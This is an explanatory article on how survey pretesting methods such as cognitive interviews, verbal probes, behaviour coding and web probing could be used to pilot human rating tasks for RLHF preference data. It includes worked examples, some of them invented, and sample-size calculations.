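# Cognitive interviewing and survey pretesting as models for piloting annotation tasks

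## What does survey pretesting have to do with rating chatbot answers?

In a survey pretest, researchers try out a questionnaire on a small number of people before the main survey begins. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, says the purpose is to catch questions that people find hard to follow or interpret differently than the researcher intended. Polling firms and statistical agencies have run such tests since about the 1930s. Companies that build chatbots also ask large numbers of people a question, often a short one such as "which response is more helpful?", and use the answers to train the chatbot. If people interpret "helpful" differently than the company intended, the chatbot will be trained on their interpretation.

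### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a rater, meaning anyone who labels, scores or compares items for a dataset, reads a user's prompt and two answers from a language model and picks one. Developers then use many of these choices, known as preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model stands in for the raters at this last stage, so any misunderstanding they shared carries over into the language model's training.

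*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) includes an item in which a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other starts with mayonnaise and mustard, then claims that mayonnaise serves as a weapon, and ends by offering more recipes. When asked which answer was more helpful, one rater chose the second. The rater may have had a good reason, but we can't tell from the recorded choice.

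### Four steps between question and answer

Survey methodologists have a standard account of how people answer questions. Roger Tourangeau set it out in a paper for a 1983 seminar on psychology and surveys, now among the National Academies' *Background Papers*. The respondent understands the question, retrieves the relevant facts from memory, makes a judgment if the question calls for one, and selects a response. Tourangeau uses the example of asking whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One person may think "two weeks" means this calendar week and the one before. Another may remember two similar visits as one, remember a visit but not its date, or leave a visit out to avoid embarrassment. Respondents also don't always take the steps in order, and may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

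The beef patties example can go through the same steps. The account below is guesswork about one rater, but there is evidence that raters do have trouble at several of these steps.

Effortmark's *Book review* outlines the later four-step model, in which comprehension includes linking a question's key terms to the relevant concepts. The key term here is "helpful". The user wanted something interesting, and the mayonnaise answer contains the word "interesting" three times, so a rater who took "helpful" to mean "gives the user what the user literally asked for" might well prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine three raters who take the word to mean, respectively, informative, emotionally supportive and actionable. In the instrument of de Langis and colleagues, raters gave a reason after each choice from a short menu that listed "more accurate" and "more concise" separately from "more helpful",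 so a rater could fairly wonder whether accuracy was part of helpfulness or an alternative to it.

Survey respondents retrieve the facts about a doctor's visit from memory, whereas raters find most of what they need on the screen, so retrieval for them is largely reading, with some background knowledge (of cooking, in this case) to check the text against. De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text and had raters uncover it with the mouse, which showed what they read. Raters skipped more and more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they went on to reject, and they went back to the prompt in only about a quarter of trials. Some of this may come from the method, since several participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, which could have led them to skip text. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read about as much as pairs who agreed, so skipping did no obvious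 damage. Still, a rater can easily judge an answer without reaching its last paragraph.

At the judgment step, the rater has to weigh relevance against entertainment, or a short useful reply against a long one that seems to offer more. Few people already have an opinion on two paragraphs they have never seen, so they form one on the spot, and it can change the next time. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. They suspect that the reply looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

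Finally, the rater must map the judgment onto the options, which here means choosing one answer or the other. A rater who thinks both answers are bad, or that they are equal, cannot record that view. Raters can also click the wrong answer by mistake, and in this experiment they could not go back to correct it.

The model assumes that respondents are trying to answer well. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still finds it productive but wants it supplemented, partly with work on satisficing, the habit of taking shortcuts to an acceptable answer. This addition makes sense for raters, who often work for small payments. Participants in the mouse-tracking study, for example, received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

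### Reliability, validity and three kinds of "pilot"

In survey research, the instrument is everything the respondent sees and answers. For a rating task, it includes the wording of the question, the instructions and examples, the response options, the screen layout and the order of items. The construct is the quality the designers want to measure, such as helpfulness. An instrument is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, across raters or for one rater over time. It is valid if the result captures the construct.

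Reliability is much easier to check than validity. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) explain in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that nobody can measure validity directly, so dataset builders use stand-ins such as agreement between raters. Agreement was modest in the beef-patty dataset, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klie and colleagues add that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. The lack of a guarantee matters most here, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently and agree with every other rater who takes it that way. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that consistency checks cannot find such a misreading. When raters are giving preferences, low agreement does not prove that the instrument is bad, because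 two people can understand a question identically and honestly prefer different answers.

"Pilot" often refers to any of three quite different activities that might reveal a misreading before data collection starts.

A pretest examines the survey questions themselves. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, a 2025 paper, describes a pretest for a survey of software engineers' attitudes to AI. The researchers asked nine Google engineers, then eight in a second round, to think aloud about the draft questions. They wanted to learn whether the engineers understood the questions, could recall what they needed and could fit their answers to the scale. These checks resemble the four steps above.

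A trial run examines the procedure, as in *ReAct* (2022), a dataset of review comments labelled for whether anyone could act on them. *ReAct* had raters work through 50 comments before its main collection of 6,250 labels. The raters reported nothing unclear and took about ten minutes, as planned, and the researchers went ahead. Asking raters whether the task is clear helps, but it can miss misreadings because people who misread a question usually find it clear.

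A qualification test evaluates the rater. *Did they answer?* (2021), a study of how witnesses at hearings respond to questions, required candidates to label the examples from the instructions and other unambiguous cases correctly, give explanations that fitted their labels, and take at least as long as reading would require. Such a test screens out careless raters, but it also screens out people who read the instructions differently from the designers, as if the fault were theirs. If half the candidates fail, the question may be the problem, but a qualification test has no step for checking that.

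Survey methodologists use the word "pretest" in different ways. In *Pretesting*, Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues (2016) use it for all testing before data collection, including the pilot study, or dress rehearsal. The narrower sense distinguishes testing the question from testing the procedure, so a dress rehearsal is a pretest only if someone examines how people understood the question.

For about fifty years, survey researchers mostly did not check whether respondents understood their questions. Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, trace pretesting to the mid-1930s or soon after. In a conventional pretest, interviewers gave the questionnaire to a handful of people as they would in the real survey, then met to report what had gone wrong. One leading expert thought 12 to 25 interviews were enough to reveal the major weaknesses,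 and another thought 20 to 50 were. Presser and colleagues know of no scientific evidence for that confidence. Their main objection is that a respondent can misunderstand a multiple-choice question and still answer it without showing any trouble, so the interviewer has nothing to report. In a 1993 protocol for its own staff, the US Census Bureau conceded that pretests had tended to concentrate on operations rather than on respondents' understanding.

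The change came from psychology. In June 1983, according to the National Academies' *The Seminar*, 22 cognitive scientists, survey researchers and statisticians met at St. Michaels, Maryland, to work out how cognitive science and survey research could help each other. The advance reading included Tourangeau's four steps. Two years later the US National Center for Health Statistics set up the first "cognitive laboratory", whose staff routinely tested draft questions by interviewing people about how they arrived at their answers.

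### How far the analogy holds

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that labelling data is enough like answering a survey for the survey literature to apply. A labelling screen, such as the one OpenAI used for its early chatbot model InstructGPT, presents a question and a set of closed answers, just as a web survey does. Both kinds of work also need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. The paper therefore offers findings about survey respondents as hypotheses about raters. For instance, respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believe they already know the concept. "Helpful" is the sort of word people believe they know, and three of the questions on the InstructGPT screen had extra information behind a link or rollover. Eckman and colleagues suspect that definitions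 belong in the question itself, but they know of no research that tests this on raters.

Some findings from survey research carry over to labelling tasks. In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, splitting a hate-speech labelling task over two screens changed the labels, as survey research would predict. Other findings may not carry over. Methodologists have long worried that a "don't know" option invites laziness, but in one experiment that gave half the raters this option, fewer than three percent used it and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

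Eckman and colleagues concede three differences between surveys and rating tasks. A survey asks a person many different questions and then ends, while a rater answers the same question about one item after another, often until they choose to quit. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while raters mostly judge something else. Finally, a survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while labels are used to train a model that predicts labels for unrated items.

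Raters answer the same question for every item, so any fault in it recurs each time. That repetition is a reason to test the question, but it also limits what a short test can show. An interview over five comparisons captures how a newcomer reads the question, but by the two-hundredth comparison a rater may have settled into a rule of thumb that no interviewer heard. Eckman and colleagues report a drift of this kind in hate-speech labelling, where raters flagged fewer of the tweets that came later, for reasons the experiment could not establish. The variety of items also limits a short test, because "helpful" may be clear for a recipe and unclear for a question about grief.

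Raters judge an object rather than report on themselves, but this difference from surveys matters less than it seems to. Judging an object removes most of the memory failures that surveys contend with but introduces reading failures. Understanding the question is no easier, and may be harder, because the rater has to decide whether "helpful" means helpful to the user or to the rater. Eckman and colleagues note that preference data often aim to capture personal opinion, which makes rating more like answering a survey.

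The analogy with survey pretesting is weakest when ratings are used for prediction. A misread question is always an error in a survey's results, but for a developer it is an error only if it changes which answers win. For many pairs it will not, because the more informative answer is also the more actionable one. So a developer can reasonably ask for evidence that a clearer question produces a better model, which survey research never had to show. Testing the reward model on new comparisons does not provide that evidence if they were collected with the same question, since any shared misreading will be in both the training and test data.

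Eckman and colleagues discuss pretesting in one short paragraph. They write that for many surveys, researchers spend weeks or months drafting, testing and revising questions until most people understand them in a similar way, and then try the survey on a small group to check response rates and times. Eckman and colleagues call the first step cognitive interviewing. They suggest that such testing "could improve the instructions and prompts given to labelers". They list the idea among approaches for future research and ran no interviews with raters. Two years later, Ghafouri and colleagues name cognitive interviews as one way to discover that raters interpret a criterion differently, but they did not run any either.

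## How does a cognitive interview show what a question means to the person answering?

Nearly everything known about cognitive interviewing comes from tests of ordinary questionnaires. In a cognitive interview, a person answers draft questions one-to-one with an interviewer and talks through how they understood each question and reached their answer. The question-evaluation centre at the US National Center for Health Statistics uses these interviews more than any other method, according to CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*.

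### From draft question to second round

In *Cognitive Interviewing*, a University of Michigan guideline, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong tell researchers to write down what they want each question to capture before they test it. Without such a statement, an interviewer can learn how someone reads a question but can't call it a misreading. A company that has never settled whether "helpful" includes accuracy would have this problem, which is worth discovering before it pays for any interviews.

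A cognitive interview takes two or three times as long as asking the same questions in a survey, and people can tolerate about 90 minutes at most. Lenzner, Neuert and Otto (2016), in *Cognitive Pretesting*, a guideline from the German research institute GESIS, estimate that 20 to 25 questions fit in that time, so researchers with a long questionnaire test only the questions that worry them. A rating task has only one question, so the researcher chooses which pairs of answers to test instead. If one answer in a pair is better in every respect, people with different ideas of "helpful" will all pick it, and the interviewer will not notice that their ideas differ.

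Researchers choose participants for what they can reveal rather than at random. *Improving Survey Quality Through Pretesting* (DeMaio, Rothgeb and Hess) describes a test of disability questions for a rehearsal of the 2000 US census. Census Bureau staff held twenty interviews with disabled people, people answering for a disabled member of their household, and people with no disability. A random sample of twenty would have included few disabled people. Experience can also change how someone reads a question. *Efficient Respondent Selection for Cognitive Interviewing* (Ackermann and Blair, 2006) describes a test of a questionnaire on which a company's employees rated one another's leadership. Junior staff struggled with jargon such as "responds non-defensively to feedback", while senior managers knew it well. Engineers who test their own rating question on each other are likewise familiar with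 its terms, so they may not notice wording that would confuse annotators.

The interviewer works from a protocol, a script that contains the draft questions, follow-up questions and space for notes. Lenzner and colleagues advise interviewers to depart from the script when a participant does something unexpected. They also recommend recording every session, on video if possible, because a transcript leaves out facial expressions such as frowns.

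After the interviews, the analyst lists everything each participant said about a question beside that participant's answer. The quickest method is to decide whether each remark points to a problem, but Lenzner and colleagues warn that the result is subjective and hard for anyone else to check. Analysts can also assign codes, such as "does not understand certain words", and count them. This is more systematic, but the codes don't contain enough detail to guide a rewrite of the question, so the analyst has to return to the transcripts. CDC's researchers compare one interview with the next, and then one group of participants with another, before they draw a conclusion about the question. All these methods rely on judgment, and Blair and Conrad (2009) point out in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* that people make errors when they look for problems in an interview, just as respondents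 make errors when they answer a survey.

The researchers then reword the question and, if they have the money, interview new people about the new version. In *Cognitive Interviewing* (2005), Gordon Willis, a survey methodologist who worked at the National Center for Health Statistics, describes an arithmetic problem that confused children. The reworded problem asked "How many more puppies does the poodle have than the collie?", and further interviews suggested that children now followed the comparison. Willis calls this example cognitive interviewing "in a nutshell". Lenzner and colleagues think a conventional pretest should still follow, because the interviews test single questions and not the whole questionnaire.

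### Thinking aloud

Cognitive interviewers took their first technique, the think-aloud, from psychology, where K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed it in the 1980s to study problem-solving. They theorized that thoughts pass through working memory while a person works on a task, and that the person can say them aloud as they occur. The researcher gives instructions at the start and afterwards only reminds the person to keep talking. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) explain that the researcher should therefore have little effect on what the person says.

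The theory also explains why people sometimes have little to report about how they reached an answer. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, use the example of someone who already has an opinion on mandatory sentencing. The person recalls that opinion whole and can add little except "I just know that". Raters comparing two answers they have never seen rarely have a ready-made opinion, so they should have more to report. But a rater who decides on a quick overall impression may also have little to say.

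Most people need practice before they can think aloud. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a training guide that predates his book, suggests asking participants to count the windows in their home and describe what they see as they count. He also gives an example of what an interviewer might hear after asking how many times someone has talked to a doctor in the last 12 months. The person wonders whether a neighbour who is a doctor counts, remembers a check-up and a couple of specialists, hesitates over the children's paediatrician and the chiropractor, and finally says they don't know what number to give. In a real survey, the same person might have answered "three". Willis concludes that this person recalls visits one at a time instead of estimating, and that twelve months may be too long a period. The larger fault is that the question is unclear about which contacts to count.

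Because the interviewer adds so little, participants can raise matters that nobody on the design team thought of. But many people, even after practice, just answer the question and stop, and others wander off the subject. Thinking aloud may also change how people think. Willis suspects that they put more effort into a question when they have to talk about it, though he regards the point as unsettled. This is a serious worry for rating tasks, given how the raters in the mouse-tracking experiment skimmed. With an interviewer present, they might well read to the last line, and the interviewer would never learn that they usually read the question more hastily.

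### Probing

A verbal probe is a follow-up question about the process of answering. According to Willis, researchers had come to favour probing over pure think-aloud by 1999, because it keeps the conversation on the points that interest them and participants need no training for it. The examples on the left below come from Willis, except the last, which is from Lenzner and colleagues. Those on the right are invented.

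| Kind of probe | In a survey | In a rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" | "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?" |
| Paraphrase | "Can you repeat the question I just asked in your own words?" | "What were you being asked to decide?" |
| Confidence | "How sure are you that your health insurance covers drug and alcohol treatment?" | "How sure are you about that choice?" |
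| Recall | How the person remembers having gone to the doctor five times | "Which parts of the answer do you remember?" |
| Category selection | "Can you explain why you chose this answer?" | "Why the left one?" |

Not all of these work equally well on a rating question. Lenzner and colleagues advise against paraphrasing for short factual questions, because people can recite them from memory without having thought about them. "Which response is more helpful?" isn't factual, but it is short, and a likely paraphrase, "which one helps more", wouldn't show what the person means by "helpful". The confidence probe was designed to catch people who doubt their own answer, so it may miss somebody who has misread "helpful" and has no doubts.

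Interviewers can probe concurrently, straight after each answer, or retrospectively, at the end. People still remember their thinking straight after answering, but Willis warns that by the end they may have forgotten it and make up an explanation. DeMaio and colleagues note that concurrent probes can affect the answers to later questions. This is probably worse in rating than in surveys, because raters answer the same question repeatedly. Once a rater has had to define "helpful" out loud, they can apply that definition to every remaining pair, and the interviewer can no longer observe how they would have managed without one.

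Willis recommends retrospective probing for late drafts and for questionnaires that people fill in by themselves, as raters do. QRCA Views' *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026), a trade magazine primer, still recommends it for late drafts. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a compromise called the Three-Step Test Interview. First, the participant thinks aloud while filling in the questionnaire, and the interviewer watches. The interviewer then asks about gaps in these observations, such as an unexplained pause, and only at the end asks for the participant's experiences and opinions.

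Probes can be scripted in advance or made up on the spot. Scripts help inexperienced interviewers and make interviews comparable, but Willis finds that the most productive probes often come up during the conversation, and he suggests using both. Either kind can lead the participant. Willis's example of a leading probe is "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" He prefers a probe that also mentions the possibility that the question covered any health professional. A leading probe for a rater would be "Did you mean helpful to the user?", because almost anyone would say yes.

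### Misreadings that interviews have exposed

In 2013, the GESIS pretest laboratory interviewed twenty people about four questions from the International Social Survey Programme. One question asked how important it is, from 1 to 7, that citizens may engage in "acts of civil disobedience" when they oppose what the government does. Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, report that 30 percent of the participants did not know the term and 15 percent associated it with violence. The researchers proposed "acts of nonviolent protest" instead. Another question asked how important it is that long-term residents who are not citizens can vote in "national elections". More than half of the participants thought of elections of all kinds, so the researchers proposed "nationwide elections". Both the interviews and the rewording were in German, so the two English phrases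 may not convey how different the German versions sounded.

These misreadings pushed answers in particular directions. People who connected civil disobedience with violence were more likely to rate it unimportant, and people thinking of local elections rated the vote more important than people thinking of national ones. The survey data alone would not have revealed the misreadings, because any number from 1 to 7 looks like a proper answer. Lenzner and Neuert did not test their proposed wordings, and someone who overlooked "national" may not notice "nationwide" either.

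The census disability questions produced errors in both directions. One asked whether a person had difficulty with several activities, including "see (with glasses)". Many people reported a difficulty because they wore glasses, which made disability look more common than it was. One mother reported that her son had no difficulty talking, then later mentioned that he saw a speech therapist for slurred speech. She thought the question asked whether he could talk at all.

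Blair and Conrad note that cognitive interviewers can miss such cases too, because a person who misunderstands a question rarely gets stuck on it. In a study that Ackermann and Blair analysed, participants were asked how many books they had read in the past year and a half. One reasoned, "I'm thinking I read 2 books a month, so let's say 24." The participant was satisfied with this answer, and only the arithmetic shows that it covered a single year. Raters seldom show their arithmetic, so the analyst has to rely on the reasons they give.

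### An invented example: two raters and a deposit

In this invented example, a company wants raters to choose the answer that does more for the person who wrote the prompt, and its draft question is "Which response is more helpful?" In the test prompt, a tenant writes that the landlord is keeping the deposit because of scuff marks on a wall, and asks what to do. The answer on the left explains the difference between damage and ordinary wear in four paragraphs. The answer on the right is a short letter, ready to send, that asks the landlord for an itemised bill.

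The protocol, after the exercise with the windows, runs as follows:

1. The rater judges three pairs while thinking aloud. The deposit pair comes last, and the interviewer asks nothing until the rater has chosen.
2. "How did you get to that choice?"
3. "Were you thinking of how helpful it was to you, to the person who wrote the prompt, or to someone else?"
4. "Suppose the tenant had said they already knew the rules and only needed a letter. Which would you choose?"
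5. "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?"

The open question comes before the ones that suggest ideas to the rater. Item 4 is based on vignettes from Census Bureau researchers, who asked people to classify short made-up situations, for example as "working" or "not working".

Marta thinks aloud:

> "OK, deposit. The first one goes into what counts as wear and tear, which I didn't know, actually. The other one's a letter. It's fine, it's just a letter. Left. There's a lot more in it."

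When the interviewer asks whose benefit she had in mind, she says, "Mine, I suppose, I'm the one reading it." The interviewer changes the tenant's request, but she keeps her choice because the left answer "still tells you more".

Owen says:

> "He's about to lose his money. The letter's quick, but if the landlord writes back and says no, it's damage, he's stuck. The left one gives him something to argue with. So, left."

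He says he was thinking of the tenant. When the request changes he switches to the letter at once.

Both raters chose the left answer, so a dataset would record perfect agreement. Owen answered the question the company had in mind, but Marta judged from her own perspective and treated more information as more help. The analyst might propose "Which response would do more to help the person who wrote this prompt?" That wording makes clear whose benefit counts, but it may not change Marta's preference for detail. She could sincerely believe that the tenant, too, is better off with more to read, in which case she would be disagreeing with the company rather than misunderstanding the question. For the second round, the analyst would want new raters and some pairs in which the more detailed answer is clearly not what the user asked for.

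What the analyst can't say after two interviews is whether Marta is one rater in three or one in fifty.

### How many interviews are enough?

Cognitive interviews aren't designed to estimate how common a misreading is, but how common it is affects the chance of hearing it at all. Suppose a share p of people have a certain problem with a question, and an interview reveals the problem with probability d when it is there. A single interview then uncovers it with probability p × d and misses it with probability 1 − pd. If the interviews are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − pd)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

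1 − (1 − pd)^n.

This is Blair and Conrad's formula, and some values worked out from it are below.

| Share affected (p) | Chance an interview reveals it (d) | 5 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1 in 3 | 1 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.5 | 60% | 94% | over 99% |

A handful of interviews will probably expose a misreading that a third of raters share, but rarer problems take many more. Blair and Conrad calculate that a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects 5 percent of people requires 58 interviews if every interview with an affected person reveals it, and 148 if only 40 percent do.

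Researchers can do little about p, but they can partly influence d. In the deposit example, Marta's reading came out only when the interviewer asked whose benefit she had in mind. An interviewer who had asked only for a choice and a reason would have heard two sensible reasons for the same answer and might have missed her reading. Nobody can measure d separately from p in practice, so the formula is more useful as a warning than for planning. It also assumes a random sample and interviews that don't influence one another. An interviewer who has decided by the third session which question is bad will tend to keep finding the same fault, so more interviews add less than the formula predicts.

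Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size with real interviews. They took sixty questions from established surveys and altered each one so that it would cause at least one problem for some people. Ten interviewers, most of them new to the method, each held nine interviews with residents of the Ann Arbor, Michigan, area, using think-aloud and scripted probes. Coders found 210 different problems in the 90 interviews. Blair and Conrad then drew many random samples of 5, 10, 15 interviews and so on, and counted how many of the 210 problems each sample contained.

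Samples of 5 interviews found 47 problems on average, less than a quarter of the total. Ten interviews found about a third, twenty found about half, and it took fifty to find 80 percent. Three experts rated how often each problem would occur and how badly it would distort answers. By their ratings, small samples caught proportionally more of the serious problems, but with 25 interviews about a fifth of the most serious ones still had less than a 50 percent chance of being found. These ratings are a rough measure of seriousness, because the experts agreed only weakly with one another (an average correlation of 0.23).

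These figures may be too pessimistic for a rating task. The interviews averaged 34 minutes and covered sixty questions, or about half a minute per question including probes. An experienced interviewer who spends an hour on a single question and a dozen pairs of answers should have a much higher d. But the figures may also be too optimistic, because the 210 problems are only those that came up at least once in 90 interviews, and nobody knows how many never did. A separate question is whether every problem the coders counted would have spoiled answers in a real survey.

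Willis argues that small samples are acceptable because the interviews aren't meant for statistics, one interview can be enough to reveal a fault, and well-chosen participants make up for small numbers. Blair and Conrad agree that one interview can be enough, but nobody knows in advance whether it will be the fifth or the fiftieth. Current recommendations vary widely. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite a range of 5 to 15 per round and prefer a few careful interviews to many perfunctory ones, CDC describes samples of 20 to 50, and Lenzner and colleagues settle for around 20 because transcripts take so much work to analyse. Approval rules have also affected sample sizes. Ackermann and Blair mention that under US government contracts, researchers needed official approval, which could take months, to hold more than nine interviews on one version of a questionnaire.

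The number of problems found also depends on who the participants are. In the same 90 interviews, Ackermann and Blair found that college graduates revealed nearly six more problems each than people with only a high-school education. Age and sex made no significant difference. Graduates may have been better at describing their difficulties, which would make d higher for them. If so, a test with articulate volunteers could seem thorough but miss how less articulate raters understand the question. But only twelve of the ninety participants had no more than a high-school education, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

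### Probes without an interviewer

Web probing shows written probes on the screen after a survey question and uses a larger online sample. Probing inside a survey is older than the web. When US officials redesigned the survey behind the monthly unemployment rate in the early 1990s, they asked people with more than one job how they had decided which was their main job. DeMaio and colleagues report that only 63 percent had named the job at which they worked the most hours, which was the official definition of a main job.

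Lenzner and Neuert compared web probing with face-to-face interviews on the four questions about citizenship and national identity. In May 2014, 508 members of an online panel answered the questions and written versions of the kinds of probe that interviewers had put to the twenty laboratory participants the year before. Both methods exposed nearly the same problems and led to identical rewordings of all four questions. The interviews revealed two difficulties that the web answers didn't. The web answers revealed one that the interviews had missed, which was that 2 percent of people were unfamiliar with the phrase "citizen of the world". By the formula, twenty interviews have at most a one-in-three chance of finding a problem that rare.

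The agreement on rewordings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers and what they noticed in one set could have guided them in the other. Having a separate team analyse each set would have been a stricter test. The web sample was also better educated, and all four questions asked about attitudes, though the focus on attitudes matters less for rating tasks, which also mostly ask for opinions.

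The large online sample did let the researchers estimate roughly how common the problems were. Among online respondents, 23 percent had not thought of national elections and would have answered differently if they had, compared with 15 percent of the twenty people interviewed. The gap was larger for some problems. Thirty percent of interview participants found "civil disobedience" unfamiliar, but only 5 percent of the online panel said so. Lenzner and Neuert suspect that people in the laboratory first said they weren't sure of the term and then worked out a meaning when probed, whereas people on the web went straight to the probe.

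On average, 14 percent of web respondents gave no usable answer because they skipped the probe, typed a word or two, or copied a definition from the internet. Raters paid by the item have at least as much reason to do the same, and they can now ask a chatbot for the definition. Lenzner and Neuert recommend recruiting more people than the analysis needs, but a larger sample doesn't make up for the lack of follow-up questions. If Marta had seen "How did you get to that choice?" on a screen, she might have typed "more information", and nobody would have been there to ask, "More information for whom?"

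## What can be learned from watching people answer?

Cognitive interviewers ask people how they reached an answer, whereas behaviour coders listen to recordings of ordinary survey interviews and count how often something goes wrong with each question, such as the respondent having to ask what it means.

Survey organisations first used such counts to supervise their interviewers. According to Ongena and Dijkstra (2006), in *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews*, Charles Cannell, Floyd Fowler and Kent Marquis devised the first scheme in 1968, with twelve codes and no need for a tape recorder. Fowler, in *Using Behavior Coding to Evaluate Survey Questions*, recalls that researchers later noticed certain questions causing trouble however much training the interviewers had received, and wondered whether the counts could identify bad questions. Reviewers strongly criticised the first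 funding application to test this. Cannell thought they were uninformed and appealed, and the project got its funding.

### Counting trouble

For *New Techniques for Pretesting Survey Questions* (Cannell, Oksenberg and colleagues, 1989), six interviewers telephoned 60 people and asked them sixty questions from existing health surveys. Three experienced interviewers learned the coding scheme in a few hours and then listened to the recordings. For each question, they noted whether the interviewer read it exactly, changed it slightly, changed its meaning or stopped partway. They also noted whether the respondent interrupted with an answer, asked for clarification or a repeat, gave an adequate answer, qualified it ("I think it was May"), gave an inadequate one, said "don't know" or refused.

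An answer was "adequate" if the interviewer could record it in the form the question required, so a wrong answer could be adequate. The coders ignored what the interviewer did after reading the question, because it was mostly a reaction to the respondent. They counted each behaviour at most once per interview. A behaviour's rate for a question is the number of interviews in which it occurred, divided by the number in which the interviewer asked the question.

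Cannell and colleagues treated a question as a problem if any one kind of trouble occurred in at least 15 percent of interviews. That threshold is a convention, and Fowler says in the report's chapter on interviewers' ratings that researchers have to decide for themselves when a rate amounts to a problem. In 60 interviews, 15 percent is nine people, with a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so a question at 12 percent may be no better than one at 17 percent.

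The counts below are invented. They come from 60 imaginary telephone interviews, and bold marks the rates of 15 percent or more.

| Question | Interviewer changes the meaning | Respondent interrupts | Asks for clarification | Qualifies the answer | Gives an inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many times did you use a chatbot last week, not counting the ones on shopping sites?" | 4 (7%) | **16 (27%)** | 5 (8%) | 6 (10%) | 5 (8%) |
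| "When did you first use a chatbot?" | 2 (3%) | 0 | **11 (18%)** | **14 (23%)** | **31 (52%)** |
| "Was the last answer a chatbot gave you helpful?" | 0 | 0 | 1 (2%) | 2 (3%) | 3 (5%) |

The question about last week sounds finished at the comma, so people answer there and never hear the part about shopping sites. Fowler reports that interruptions often happen because a definition follows what sounds like a complete question. The question about first use resembles his example "When did you move to New York?", which people could answer with a date, a number of years or "after college". Some people who ask for clarification might also want to know whether the voice assistant on their phone counts.

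One person may have said yes to the question about helpfulness because the chatbot solved the problem, and another because it was polite, even though the question looks fine.

In the real study, 36 of the 60 questions drew inadequate answers from at least 15 percent of people. When interviewers asked "When was the last time you had a general physical examination or checkup?", 87 percent of people gave an inadequate answer. The interviewers needed a month and a year, but the wording of the question didn't make that clear.

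The counts are fairly repeatable. Fowler describes a test in which two separate interviewing staffs used the same questionnaire, and their rates for each question correlated at between 0.6 and 0.8. Some behaviours were easier to recognise than others. In the 1989 study, agreement between coders, corrected for chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect), was 0.93 for requests for clarification and 0.56 for qualified answers. Coding also adds little expense, since it uses interviews that a conventional pretest would hold anyway.

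### Trouble without a cause, and misreadings without trouble

A high rate of inadequate answers identifies a problem question but often doesn't explain the problem. DeMaio and colleagues describe a Census Bureau question that asked about the previous week's supermarket spending on food and ended with a list of items to exclude, the last of which was cigarettes. Only 70 percent of respondents gave an adequate or qualified answer. The coders' written notes showed why: some people had responded to the end of the question by telling the interviewer that they didn't smoke.

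Behaviour coders miss misreadings that cause no hesitation. Cannell and colleagues added probes to further interviews and found twelve questions that at least 15 percent of people misunderstood. Requests for clarification had identified only five of these. One of the probed questions asked whether people had done any exercise, sports or physically active hobbies in the past four weeks. When probed, about a third of those who had said no mentioned some exercise, mostly walking, which they had not thought worth reporting. People did not seem to doubt their interpretations, so they had no reason to ask for clarification.

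The count of twelve may be slightly too high, because someone who has to define a term on the spot may give a definition that played no part in their original answer. Even so, the gap between twelve and five is large.

### When the rater is alone

When a rating screen replaces the interviewer, most of what a behaviour coder counts disappears. The software shows the question in the same words every time, nobody can interrupt it, and a choice between two buttons cannot produce an inadequate answer, which was by far the most common sign of trouble in the 1989 study.

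The software can log other things instead. The explanations in this table are possibilities, not findings.

| What the software logs | If the question is at fault | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A long time on one pair | The rater can't work out what "helpful" covers | The answers are long, or the phone rang |
| Opening the help text | The term is unclear | The rater is conscientious |
| Changing the answer | The rater noticed a different meaning on rereading | The mouse slipped |
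| Skipping a pair | Neither option fits | The topic is upsetting |
| A written comment | The instructions don't cover the case | The rater wants better pay |
| Going back and forth between the answers | The rater doesn't know which quality should count more | The answers are equally good |

The behaviour in every row can have a cause other than a flawed question. Behaviour coders have the same difficulty, but they can compare sixty questions and examine the worst ones most closely. Raters answer one question about many pairs, so comparing times or skips mostly identifies difficult pairs. If the wording slows every rater down on every pair, there is no easier question in the log to compare it with.

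### How raters read

de Langis and colleagues, whose mouse-tracking experiment supplied the beef patties example, believe theirs is the first study of how raters read. They took 1,000 prompts, each with two answers, from an existing collection of preference data, and recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs each, so that three people judged every pair. A visit to the prompt or to an answer counted as reading if the mouse stayed there for at least a second, and as re-reading if it had been elsewhere in between.

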